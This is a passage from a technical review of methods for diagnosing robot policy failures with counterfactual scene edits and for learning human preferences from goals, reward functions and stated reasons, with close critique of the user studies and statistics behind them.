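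Newer tools have made the editor much easier to obtain. Majumdar and colleagues used an image generator, Imagen 3, to alter photographs from the robot's cameras according to written instructions, such as adding a trash can at the edge of the table. The generator made four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model chose the best or rejected them all. The researchers predicted how often the policy would fail from the share of edited pictures that were unusual for it compared with its training pictures. Across twelve changes, the predicted failure rates differed from the real ones by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for another. The real rates came from only about 20 trials per change.

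This saves researchers the months it can take to build an accurate simulator, but it does not rerun the policy, so it produces no actions to compare with a demonstration. The edits also gave added objects inconsistent shapes between the overhead view and the view from the robot's wrist, and changed the lighting without changing the shadows. Pictures also don't show properties such as weight. This could matter for the glass mug, since a picture of a ceramic mug doesn't show how heavy or slippery it is.

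In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) rerun the policy in generated video of an edited scene. An image editor changes the overhead picture, and a video model fills in the other three camera views, then generates what all the cameras would show as the policy acts. For one policy, they compared the effects of a new background, small and large distracting toys, and an unfamiliar object to handle. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but over only a handful of conditions. In one generated video, a robot instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl reached instead for a banana, which was more familiar. The runs lasted only eight seconds, people had to score them, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere.

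Video models of this kind, called world models, are already good at comparing policies. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), scores from generated runs correlated with real-world results at 0.989. The counterfactual search is harder because it requires the model to predict the effect of one small change correctly. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models on pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeds less often in one scene than in the other. On one set of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the size of the change.

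World models also tend to predict success too often. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked in simulation which actions failed, and found that a released model rated about 80% of the failures on one set of tasks as likely successes. Further training on failed and successful runs lowered this to about 30%, but the share of real successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training on counterfactuals, with an average error in predicted success rates of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

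A video model that overpredicts success is a particular problem when the search is for edits that lead to success. If the generated video shows the gripper closing on the mug when it would really have slipped off, the policy continues as if it held the mug. Its actions may then match the demonstration, and the owner gets a question about a feature that had nothing to do with the crash. It would be sensible to test a promising edit on the real robot before asking the owner, at least when the test is as simple as swapping one mug for another.

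Researchers can also turn a real room into a three-dimensional scene, which keeps the camera views consistent. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) scans the workspace and then each object separately, once per task. *φ-RIE* (2026) divides a captured scene into objects that can move independently and fills in the background behind them. A system with such a scene could easily remove the coffee table or move the mug.

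With all of these tools, people have to choose which features to vary. Majumdar and colleagues chose twelve changes, and Choromanski and colleagues chose four. Choosing the features is therefore now a bigger obstacle than making the edits.

### Luck, ties and missing causes

A single matching run is conclusive only if the policy and its surroundings behave the same way every time. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, reran a robot policy called π0.5 from identical simulated starts, and about a third of the outcomes flipped. On one task it succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes and then in 8 of the same 16. If a policy succeeded in a fifth of its runs regardless of the scene, testing 108 edits once each would produce about 22 successes by chance. Matching a demonstration step by step is stricter than succeeding, but some edits could still pass by chance.

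Repeating the runs solves this, but many repeats are needed. Abbas and Seraj calculate that 32 pairs of runs are enough to reliably detect a change of about 27 percentage points in the success rate, and that detecting a change of 14 points takes 128 pairs. Even 32 runs for each of the 108 single edits would add up to 3,456 runs.

Causes of failure can also combine. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied disturbances such as fog, blur and altered lighting in the images a robot policy receives. When both the lighting and the camera angle had changed, they estimated that correcting the lighting alone would lower one policy's risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the angle alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. Either disturbance was enough to make the policy fail, so a search that tried only one correction at a time would have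 missed most of the improvement.

If the policy failed only when both disturbances were present, correcting either one would restore success, and the two edits would tie under the formula. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may not be unique, and have the user check the features that the system identified. But users can judge whether a feature should matter much better than whether it caused the failure. When edits tie, it seems better to ask the user about each feature in turn. If the user wants the robot to ignore both, training it to do so does no harm and doesn't require identifying which one caused the failure.

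Sobolewski and colleagues also avoid most of the reruns by training a model on 1,500 simulated episodes per policy, each labelled with the disturbances present and whether the policy failed. The model then estimates from one picture how much the risk of failure would fall without each disturbance. When several disturbances occurred together, its estimates for the policy above differed from the measured reductions by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.24 for the best of three vision-language models. The method covers only the kinds of disturbance labelled in its training data, so it too depends on a predefined list.

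The real cause of the failure may not be among the listed features. In one test by Peng and colleagues, the goal was in a different corner from the one in training, but the system could edit only colours and which objects were present. The correct answer was that none of the listed features caused the failure, which tells the owner little about what went wrong.

The cause of a failure may be the wording of the instruction rather than something in the scene. Abbas and Seraj told a simulated arm to put the cube then the banana in the bowl, and it usually let go of the cube too early. They replayed 21 of these moments, changing only the wording and keeping the pictures, the robot's position and the policy's random noise fixed. Calling the cube something else made no difference, but putting "in the bowl" right after the cube left only one to three early releases. In full runs, the same policy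 succeeded in 57 of 64 episodes with the clearer instruction and 13 with the original. A search over colours and shapes would have missed this cause, although it also works by changing one thing, rerunning the policy and seeing what happens.

### Changing the behaviour instead of the scene

A counterfactual can also keep the starting scene and change what the agent does. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares the original behavior with the changed one to explain a reward function that a machine has learned. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight earns a reward of 4, while one that swerves towards the other lane earns 2. Someone who sees both can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving, or perhaps being close to the other lane.

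These explanations answer a different question from Peng's. If the robot had learned a reward function, its owner could see whether fetching the glass mug scores higher than leaving it. If it does, that would mean the robot has the right goal but lacks the skill. But if the only mug in the room is glass, no change in behaviour can show whether a ceramic one would score differently. The method also needs a reward function to explain, and a policy trained only by copying demonstrations does not have one.

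Wehner and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world representing a burning building with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. A learning algorithm inferred a reward function from 1,000 runs by an expert agent. The researchers then generated pairs of paths that start in the same state and scored each pair on six criteria. In a good pair, the paths are short and similar but differ greatly in reward (the researchers call this difference validity). A good pair also differs from the pairs already shown, starts at a moment when the choice of action matters, and has an alternative path that a trained agent might plausibly take.

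They compared three ways of generating the pairs. One searches a tree of possible actions, one deviates from the original path a few times and then follows the agent's policy, and one acts at random:

| Method | Average quality score | Seconds per explanation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.8 |
| Deviate, then follow the policy | 1.32 | 5.46 | 5.0 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.4 |

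To find out how informative the pairs were, they trained a neural network on 800 of them and had it predict the rewards of unseen paths. Networks trained on pairs from the tree search did best, and those trained on random pairs did much worse. Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the explanations left out much of the reward function. Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward contributed most to informativeness, while keeping the paths short barely helped.

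The last result probably applies more to neural networks than to people, who can compare only a few things at once and may well need short examples. Wehner and colleagues also make this point. They used one reward function in one environment, described each path to the network with 46 hand-made features, and did not show the explanations to people. Peng and colleagues did show people their edited scenes, and asked them what had gone wrong and whether it should matter.

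## Whether people judge relevance by the goal: the 2023 user study

Before testing whether edited scenes help people, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot to check whether people could identify the relevant features without them. Five people each watched the robot fail at five randomly chosen tasks in VIMA, the simulated tabletop where a robot arm has to put one object on another. They then picked the relevant features from a list. None of them picked the right set more often than chance.

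If the list holds the colour and shape of both objects, it has 16 possible subsets, so someone who picks one at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The probability of guessing two of the five tasks right is only about 3%. If the researchers calculated chance this way, each participant probably got at most one task right.

Two participants listed too many features. When the task was "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the two shapes mattered, but these participants also listed both colours. They told the researchers that they included everything because they couldn't tell how each feature would affect the robot. The other three listed too few, leaving out the shape of the blue pan because they took the present scene for granted.

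The first group seems to have considered what might make the robot fail, while the second considered what the task required. A long list is a sensible answer to the first question, because a trained policy can depend on almost anything. Peng and colleagues describe the pilot as a test of whether people can tell why a policy failed, but they scored the answers by what the task required. The two questions can have different right answers, since a robot can fail because of a feature that should not matter. In the main study, the researchers asked them separately.

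### Five kinds of change

Peng and colleagues presented the main study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. The 20 participants, aged 18 to 35, took part in person at MIT, and two of them had worked with machine learning. Participants judged an agent's failures in three simulated environments: 2D Navigation, Minigrid and VIMA. In 2D Navigation, the agent crosses an empty square to reach a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes through to the goal. For these two environments, the researchers trained the agent on only ten demonstrations, with everything always in the same place, so they could easily make it fail.

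They did this in three ways. They gave an object a new colour or shape, added a new object as a distractor, or moved something to a new place. A new colour or a distractor could be task-relevant or task-irrelevant, depending on the goal that the researchers assigned to the participant. A new location always counted as relevant. That makes five kinds of change:

| Change to the scene | Broad goal (change is irrelevant) | Narrow goal (change is relevant) |
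|---|---|---|
| The goal object has a new colour | "Go to any goal" | "Go to the yellow goal" |
| A distractor appears | "Go to the goal, ignore the distractor" | "Go to the goal, ignore the red distractor" |
| The goal is in another corner | None | No explicit goal; always relevant |

Suppose the agent learned to reach a red goal and now fails to reach a yellow one, but succeeds once the editor turns the goal red. A participant with the broad goal should say colour doesn't matter, because a goal of any colour is acceptable. A participant with the narrow goal should say it does, because the agent in the edited scene is heading for the wrong thing. Both participants see the same failure and the same edit, so any difference between their answers must come from their different goals.

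The distractor tasks are a less clean test because the scene differs as well as the goal. The researchers put the relevant distractors in the agent's way and the irrelevant ones out of it. The wording is also odd. If the goal is to "ignore the red distractor", the researchers count the distractor as relevant, but a participant could reasonably take "ignore" to mean that it isn't.

Each participant did 12 tasks. For each of the three ways of changing the scene, they did one task in 2D Navigation, one in Minigrid, and two in VIMA. The researchers collected 240 responses, 120 from VIMA and 60 from each of the other environments. A third of the tasks involved a new location, and the rest were split evenly between broad and narrow goals, so each of these three groups had about 80 responses.

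Before starting, participants learned how the environment worked, saw pictures of the colours and shapes objects could have, and looked at an example of each kind of change. The pilot followed the same protocol, so its participants presumably saw such examples too. If so, three of the five took the pan for granted even though a researcher had just shown them that objects could change.

### Spotting what had changed

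For each task, participants watched the failure and said which features, with which values, had caused it. They could name several or none. They also said whether those features should matter for the assigned goal. Then they saw the counterfactual demonstration and answered the same questions.

To be correct, an answer about the cause had to name both the right object and the right feature. When the cause was a distractor, the answer had to include every listed feature of the new object, which in VIMA meant both its colour and its shape. When the goal had moved, the correct answer was that none of the listed features was the cause.

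In all three environments, participants identified the cause significantly more often with the counterfactual demonstrations than without them (p < 0.001). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most colours and shapes.

This is good news for the method, but the question is fairly easy once the counterfactual is on the screen. The counterfactual shows the same scene with one thing changed, so participants mainly had to spot the difference. When the goal had moved, no edit worked, and the lack of a counterfactual was a strong hint that the answer was "none". In *A faster way to teach a robot*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Peng says that people are "so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning". But participants in the pilot had to imagine the alternatives themselves, and they did badly. People seem to be good at using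 a counterfactual they are shown, which is all the method requires.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the counterfactuals. Peng and colleagues call the experiment "between-subject", which normally means that different people are in each condition. But they describe each person answering first without the counterfactual and then with it. If so, the second answer would benefit from a second look at the same failure, and perhaps from practice. The number of responses doesn't settle which design they used, because 20 people doing 12 tasks each gives 240 whether a response is one answer or a pair.

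If everyone did answer twice, the researchers' chi-squared test is not quite the right one, because it assumes independent answers and two answers by the same person about the same scene are not independent. McNemar's test would suit this design better, because it counts only the people who changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The improvement would probably still be statistically significant, but neither test can separate the effect of the counterfactual from the effect of seeing the scene a second time.

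In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 70 people to two groups. Participants watched an agent in a Minecraft-like world fail to make coffee. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to say what had happened by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

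Every participant saw a video and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to do the right thing.

| What the researchers did | Correct without the pictures | Correct with the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked an essential object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an essential object | 42% | 84% |
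| Removed a non-essential object | 3% | 27% |
| All scenarios | 27% | 65% |

Practice cannot explain this difference, because both groups had the same amount. The two groups also spent about the same time on each scenario, and the group with the pictures found the work less demanding. So Peng's counterfactuals probably did help, even if the second look helped too.

In the fourth scenario, the agent failed because an object was missing, even though the recipe didn't need it. Only one of the 33 people without the pictures worked this out, which is no better than guessing. People may look for the cause of a failure among things relevant to the task, and so overlook something that affects only the policy. The scenario was somewhat artificial, since Singh and colleagues deliberately trained their agents to rely on a fixed layout. But robots trained normally also depend on things that should not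 matter, such as the height of a table.

Counterfactuals that show a single alternative don't always help. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a system that estimates house prices, and did not confirm the benefits that earlier studies had found for these counterfactuals. One possible reason is that many features of a house each affect its price a little, so one alternative reveals only a small part of what the system does, whereas it can reveal the whole cause when a robot fails because a goal is yellow instead of red.

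The counterfactuals in Peng's study were also better than a user at home could expect. The search for a counterfactual needs a demonstration of the right behaviour, and a program supplied perfect ones in place of the participants. If a real user hesitated or took a detour, the policy's actions might not match the demonstration even in the right edited scene. The study therefore measured how well people use a good counterfactual, but not how often their own demonstrations would produce one.

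### Judging whether it should matter

The main study's second question, whether the changed feature should matter, is more directly about how people interpret preferences. When participants had a narrow goal, such as "go to the blue object", and the counterfactual showed the agent succeeding with a red one, they said 79% of the time that the change was not valid for their goal. Their answers differed significantly between the narrow goals and the corresponding broad ones (p < 0.001, Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired answers).

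Peng and colleagues conclude that people judge each feature by the reward they have in mind and "do not indiscriminately view all concepts similarly". They add that people have preferences the task definition leaves out, and that a robot can ask about these.

The first conclusion is limited but well supported. If people treated all features alike, or always called colour irrelevant, changing the goal would not have changed their answers. The 79% is less precise than it looks, because it is based on about 80 answers. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 9 percentage points, but it is probably wider because each person gave about four answers.

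Peng and colleagues report only that the answers differed, not how often people with a broad goal correctly accepted the change. Suppose these participants had wrongly rejected half of the changes. With about 80 answers of each kind, a simple comparison of 79% with 50% would still give a p-value below 0.001. People's answers would clearly depend on the goal, but the robot would miss half of its chances to learn that a feature doesn't matter.

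Participants with a narrow goal failed to reject the change about one time in five, which is more harmful than wrongly rejecting it. A user who wrongly says that colour matters only deprives the robot of some extra training examples, but one who wrongly says that it doesn't will get a robot that has practised going to goals of every colour when they wanted only the yellow one. Some of these mistakes may come from the confusing distractor tasks and others from carelessness, but they happened even though the goals mentioned the relevant feature.

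That last detail also makes the result harder to interpret, because a participant who reads "go to the yellow goal" and is then asked whether colour matters can answer by noticing that yellow is a colour. In the examples that Peng and colleagues give, the narrow goal always specifies something about the object or distractor that the broad goal leaves out. A short program that looked for colour and shape words in the instruction could answer these examples correctly without any information about the goal's purpose.

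A better test would use goals that make a feature relevant without naming it. "Get a mug that I can put in the microwave" doesn't mention material, but it rules out metal. "Get a mug for my pens" leaves the material open. If people said that material matters for the first request but not the second, they could not simply be matching the feature's name to words in the request. The maze experiments by Ho and colleagues come closer to this test because participants had to work out which obstacles were relevant. However, they were planning their own moves, not teaching a robot.

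### Assigned goals and people's own

The participants in Peng's study had no stake in whether an agent reached a yellow square or a red one. The researchers assigned them their goals, and the narrow goals stated the part that the robot had not learned, so the preference was underspecified only for the robot.

The study's participants were told which goal to pursue, but nobody has told the owner of the glass mug whether glass counts. If the robot asks, the owner may have a firm view that they hadn't mentioned, or they may make up their mind on the spot. The study shows that people's answers about relevance depend on the goal they are given. People may also hold unstated preferences that a robot could uncover by asking, but this is a plausible inference rather than a finding of the study.

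Researchers have good reason to assign goals, because they need to know the right answer to score the participants. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues made sure that participants cared about every task-relevant feature, to isolate the effect of directing people's attention. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues also measured success by normalized reward, which compares the true reward of the robot's behaviour with the best and worst available. Researchers can calculate this only if they know the true reward function.

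*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) takes the other approach. Twelve people taught a simulated robot their own preferences about how far it should stay from a person and from a stove in different situations. The researchers had no correct answers to check the results against, so they asked participants to inspect four unlabelled models of each feature and rate how well each one matched what they wanted. One model had learned nothing about the participant's preferences, and the others had learned from the participant's first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers.

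Ratings like these show whether people are satisfied with the result, but not whether they could have said beforehand which features mattered to them. Researchers could test that by asking people to list those features, then showing them scenes in which each feature varies and checking whether their choices match the list. An owner who says that material doesn't matter, but always picks the ceramic mug, would have given the robot a wrong answer even though nobody had assigned a goal.

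### Writing goals and rewards from scratch

The pilot suggests that people are bad at listing what matters. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) is more encouraging. It found that people without AI expertise wrote reward functions about as well as they wrote goals. This surprised the researchers, since most people are used to stating goals and few have written a reward function.

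In the study, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". A reward function is a table that gives points for taking an action while some fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car transporting a passenger. For each video, they had to write a goal and a reward function that would produce the same behaviour. The interface listed the six or seven facts that described the scene and the four or five possible actions.

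Rani and colleagues use D for the task (the starting scene, the possible actions and their effects), τ for the behaviour in the video, and O for a goal or reward function.

- O is correct if τ is an optimal way to satisfy it in D. For a goal, this means the shortest way, and for a reward function, the way that earns the most points, with later points worth less.
- O is underspecified if some other behaviour τ′ is optimal too.
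- O is overspecified if it is correct and not underspecified, but a smaller O′ would also do. The size |O| is the number of facts in a goal, or the number of nonzero entries in a reward table.

Suppose the video shows a robot carrying a suitcase from the lobby to the office and putting it down. The goal "the suitcase is on the office floor" is enough, because the shortest way to achieve it is the behaviour in the video. Adding "the robot is in the office" makes the goal overspecified. The second fact alone would be an incorrect goal, because the robot would walk to the office and leave the suitcase behind. If there were two equally short corridors to the office, even the first goal would be underspecified, since the robot could take either.

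A reward function that gives zero points for everything is the extreme case of underspecification, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Rani and colleagues use it to prove that reward functions can fit some behaviours that no goal fits, such as a pointless detour. The proof is valid, but a robot with this reward function would have no reason to take the detour or do anything else.

The main study gave the opposite of what the researchers expected, so they ran two follow-ups:

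| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when a fact became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, many participants included in the goal something that was true only in the middle of the video. For example, they listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. The robot can't meet that condition and the rest of the goal at the same time. In a reward function, points for holding the suitcase cause fewer problems, because the robot can earn them on the way. Once the videos showed when each fact stopped being true, people made far fewer mistakes with goals.

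Rani and colleagues expected people to leave necessary facts out of the goal, but participants mostly added facts that didn't belong. In the main study, 75% of the incorrect goals contained such facts, and hardly any lacked a necessary one. One results table contradicts the text by labelling all the incorrect answers as incomplete. The text's account is more convincing because it explains why the improved videos helped.

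Participants still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, they took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward function, and 87% of them found goals easier. In an earlier trial with three people, one said of the reward functions, "I'm very bad at this". People's confidence poorly predicted whether they would get the goal or the reward function right.

In the reverse task, another 15 people read a correct goal or reward function and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with reward functions. Guessing would give 33%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for writing, but people seem to find it much easier to recognize what a specification means than to write one. Peng's participants likewise did badly when they had to list the relevant features unaided, and better when they could react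 to an example.

These findings are compatible with the pilot's partly because the two studies scored answers differently. A list with unnecessary features was wrong in the pilot, but Rani and colleagues count an overspecified answer as correct. The two people in the pilot who added the colours of the flower and the pan might well have passed under those rules. Most of Rani's participants would have failed under the pilot's rules, since only 2 of 45 goals and 1 of 45 reward functions in the main study were both correct and minimal, and none were in the follow-ups.

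The other difference is that Rani and colleagues judged each answer in a single scene. "Put it on the blue thing" is a good instruction when a pan is the only blue object on the table, and it names one feature fewer than "put it on the blue pan". It fails only when there is also a blue bowl. The three people in the pilot who left out the pan's shape got no credit because the researchers had other tables in mind. Rani's participants never had to think about other scenes, and they chose from a short list of facts that covered everything relevant. Rani and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to more complex settings.

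In a larger study, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 409 people program a simulated household robot for tasks such as bringing someone coffee or moving a toy to the playroom (*Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*). When the starting positions could vary, a program counted as correct only if it worked from five random starts.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four interfaces. Two interfaces used reinforcement learning, so the robot worked out its own actions. In one, people stated the goals and listed which aspects of the scene and which actions the robot should consider. In the other, they stated only the goals, and the system considered everything. The third used step-by-step instructions, and the fourth used if-then rules.

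| What people wrote | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Steps in order | 72% |
| If-then rules | 68% |
| Goals only | 60% |
| Goals, relevant aspects of the scene, and actions | 51% |

People who had to list what was relevant did significantly worse than those who gave only goals. Among the participants who got the longer version wrong, 49% had left out aspects of the scene or actions that the robot needed. So when people had more things to choose from and the scenes varied, they often included too little, as three of the five pilot participants had.

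They also repeated the mistake with the suitcase. Among people who submitted incorrect programs, 38% of those with the longer version and 34% of those with goals alone had written each step as a goal instead of describing the final result. Goals were most useful when a program had to cover many possible situations. If a toy could be in any of several rooms, people who wrote only goals did better than those who wrote if-then rules, because they didn't have to account for each room.

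Ayalew and colleagues could spare people from listing which features to include with little added computing time. The median time to compute a policy was 0.047 seconds when the system considered everything and 0.008 seconds when people chose what to include. But their simulated home had four rooms and a handful of objects. In a real kitchen, the system would need some way to decide which features are worth considering, and asking the owner to list them is unlikely to work well.

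## Learning from the reasons people give for a preference

People can often say why they picked one thing over another, even if they may be bad at listing everything that matters. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect these reasons along with people's choices, and use both what the reasons mention and what they leave out. Andi Peng also led the 2023 user study, with a different team.

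If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, they imply that its weight did not matter, because they would probably have mentioned it if it had.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained inferences like this one by assuming that speakers cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, two of his maxims are to be as informative as the conversation requires and to be no more informative than that. So a cooperative speaker who cared about weight should mention it, unless it was too obvious to need saying. An agent can therefore learn from what a person leaves out, but it may draw the wrong conclusion if it misjudges what the person found obvious.

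### Choices between single features

Besides asking which mushroom a person prefers, Peng and colleagues ask which mushroom's colour they prefer, which one's size, and so on. Their reward model is again a weighted sum of features, but it also learns a score for each value of a feature, such as the tastiness of green. Training minimizes a loss, which is a number that grows when the model's predictions disagree with people's answers:

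loss = (1 − λ) · L_whole + λ · L_feature

L_whole = −Σ log P(preferred option over the other), summed over all pairs

L_feature = −Σ Σⱼ log P(preferred value of feature j over the other value), summed over all pairs and features

Both probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to whole options in L_whole and to single features in L_feature. The number λ (β in the paper) sets the balance between them, and a value of 0.5 worked best.

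Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the mushroom the person chose, 0.8 to the colour they preferred and 0.5 to the shape they preferred. Then L_whole is 0.51 and L_feature is 0.22 + 0.69, so the loss is about 0.71. Raising the score of any feature of the chosen mushroom would reduce L_whole, so the choice alone gives little guidance on which one to raise. L_feature is large mainly because of shape, so training will change the scores for shape more than the scores for colour.

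The feature questions show which value of a feature a person likes better, but not how much that feature matters to them. Someone may like green more than red and still choose mushrooms by size, so the learner also needs to see choices between whole mushrooms. As the paper defines it, a feature question has only two possible answers, so a person who doesn't care about size can't say so. The reasons people give can supply this missing information.

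### Swapping what the person left out

Peng and colleagues ask people which features were important for their choice and treat the rest as irrelevant to that choice. They don't ask which features are irrelevant, partly because there may be so many. To make new training examples, they swap the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keep the person's answer.

In the paper's example, two numbers describe each mushroom. A person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says the first feature mattered most, perhaps because it measures poison. The learner swaps the second feature's values between the mushrooms, which gives ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨10, 1⟩, and assumes the person would still prefer the mushroom without poison.

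With reward weights w₁ and w₂, the chosen mushroom's score minus the other's is −10w₁ − w₂ in the original pair and −10w₁ + w₂ in the new one. Someone who cared only about the second feature, with weights (0, −1), would have made the original choice, because the difference is 1. But in the new pair the difference is −1, so the new example counts against this explanation of the choice.

With the swap, the two pairs together fit best when w₂ is zero, for any given w₁, though other values can also fit both pairs. Weights of (−1, 3), for example, give differences of 7 and 13. Zero fits best because moving w₂ away from it raises one difference by as much as it lowers the other, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the loss from the smaller difference outweighs the gain from the larger one.

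With more features, a single reason produces many more examples. If mushrooms have six features and the person names two, the learner can swap or keep each of the other four, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, including the original pair, and so up to 15 new pairs. If both mushrooms have the same smell, swapping the smells changes nothing, and only 7 new pairs remain. Naming just one feature gives up to 31 new pairs, and naming all six gives none.

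The 15 new pairs all depend on one remark, so they are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. If the person did care about weight but didn't mention it, the eight new pairs that swap the weights could all have the wrong label.

### Irrelevant here or irrelevant everywhere

When a person didn't mention weight in explaining a choice between two mushrooms, Peng and colleagues assumed only that the difference between those two weights didn't matter for that choice. They chose this reading because it was more cautious than assuming that weight never matters, which would have let them create new mushrooms of any weight. A person who ignores weight when choosing between mushrooms of 20 and 25 grams might still refuse one of 500 grams. Peng and colleagues did not compare the two readings in an experiment.

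The broad reading yields far more comparisons from one answer than the cautious reading does. If each feature has three possible values and the person leaves four features unmentioned, the cautious reading yields at most 16 comparisons, including the original. The broad reading yields 3⁸ = 6,561, because each of the two mushrooms can take any of the three values on each of the four features.

The cautious reading also works well in some cases where people leave out something obvious. If neither mushroom is rotten, nobody will say that they chose one because it was fresh. Swapping leaves both mushrooms fresh, whereas the broad reading would create rotten ones and label some of them as preferred.

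But a linear reward function has only one weight for each feature, so even a cautious swap affects every future choice. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when it happens to be expensive. The traveller may still prefer cheap flights, other things being equal.

Suppose a traveller chooses a $300 JetBlue flight over a $200 Delta flight, and would still choose JetBlue if the prices were swapped. Both labels are correct, but together they fit best if price has no weight. An agent that learned only from these two examples would rate a JetBlue flight the same at $200 as at $300.

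Lin and colleagues avoid this by keeping a probability for every possible set of weights, so the weight on price stays uncertain and later choices can settle it. They also noticed that people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. If so, a feature that a person doesn't mention probably matters less to them than the ones they named, but it may still matter.

How far a remark applies also depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people advised tourists who were picking mushrooms. If a tourist was visiting only the patch in view, people mostly told them which mushroom to pick. If the tourist would go on to patches the adviser couldn't see, people mostly described what a feature was worth, for example by saying that spots are good.

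Sumers and colleagues then tested how well different programs could use this advice to choose mushrooms in other patches. A program that took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 points per choice. Two programs that also reasoned about why the adviser had said it, but assumed a fixed number of patches, earned 0.83 and 0.91. One that used the advice to infer how far ahead the adviser was thinking earned 0.94. An agent could similarly distinguish "I'll take the green one" from "green ones taste better", and draw broader conclusions from the second.

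### Tests of the 2024 method

Peng and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users who answered every question correctly and named exactly the features that mattered. The mushrooms had six features with three values each, and one, three or all six of them affected the reward. The researchers compared choices alone, choices with feature questions, choices with reasons, and all three together. They measured how much probability the learned model assigned to the truly best mushroom.

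The full method needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. This makes sense, since a user who names fewer features leaves more to swap. Peng and colleagues say that reasons also helped when all six features mattered. That is puzzling, because there should have been nothing to swap unless some of the randomly chosen weights were zero.

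Counting pairs also makes the method look better than it is. For each pair of mushrooms, a user who answers every feature question gives seven answers and a reason, while a user in the simplest condition gives one answer.

The second test used real descriptions of flight preferences from an online game by Lin and colleagues. In the game, one player received a reward function and described the flight they wanted, and the other had to find it. Peng and colleagues took 20 of these reward functions and had GPT-4 work out from the descriptions which of eight features mattered. The method again learned faster than one that used only choices.

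Lin and colleagues' setup is a harder test of the assumption that unmentioned features don't matter, because they drew each weight from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 with equal probability. On average, more than six of the eight features mattered. One player liked American, Delta and having more stops, but disliked long stops. That description covers four features and probably leaves out some that mattered. The method seems to tolerate such errors, perhaps because the unmentioned features usually had smaller weights. With many more choices, the choices alone could reveal these smaller weights, and the swaps might start to do harm by pulling them towards zero.

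In the last test, 36 people chose between mushrooms, 12 for each type of question. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions. The models trained on choices, feature questions and reasons together were again the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. Participants also rated the effort involved:

| Compared with choices alone | Choices and feature questions | Choices, feature questions and reasons |
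|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But by their own description, people in the last column answered the feature questions as well as giving reasons, so they had more to do than people in the middle column. It seems more likely that such small groups differed by chance than that the extra writing made the task easier. With 12 people per group, the study could also easily have missed a real increase in effort.

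The participants also answered from a reward function they had been taught to read, rather than from their own preferences, and used it to calculate each mushroom's tastiness. With the numbers in front of them, they were unlikely to forget that smell mattered or struggle to say so. The study shows that the method can use people's reasons when the features they leave out are usually irrelevant, but it does not show how often that is true in ordinary life.

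### Crediting the reason and not the coincidence

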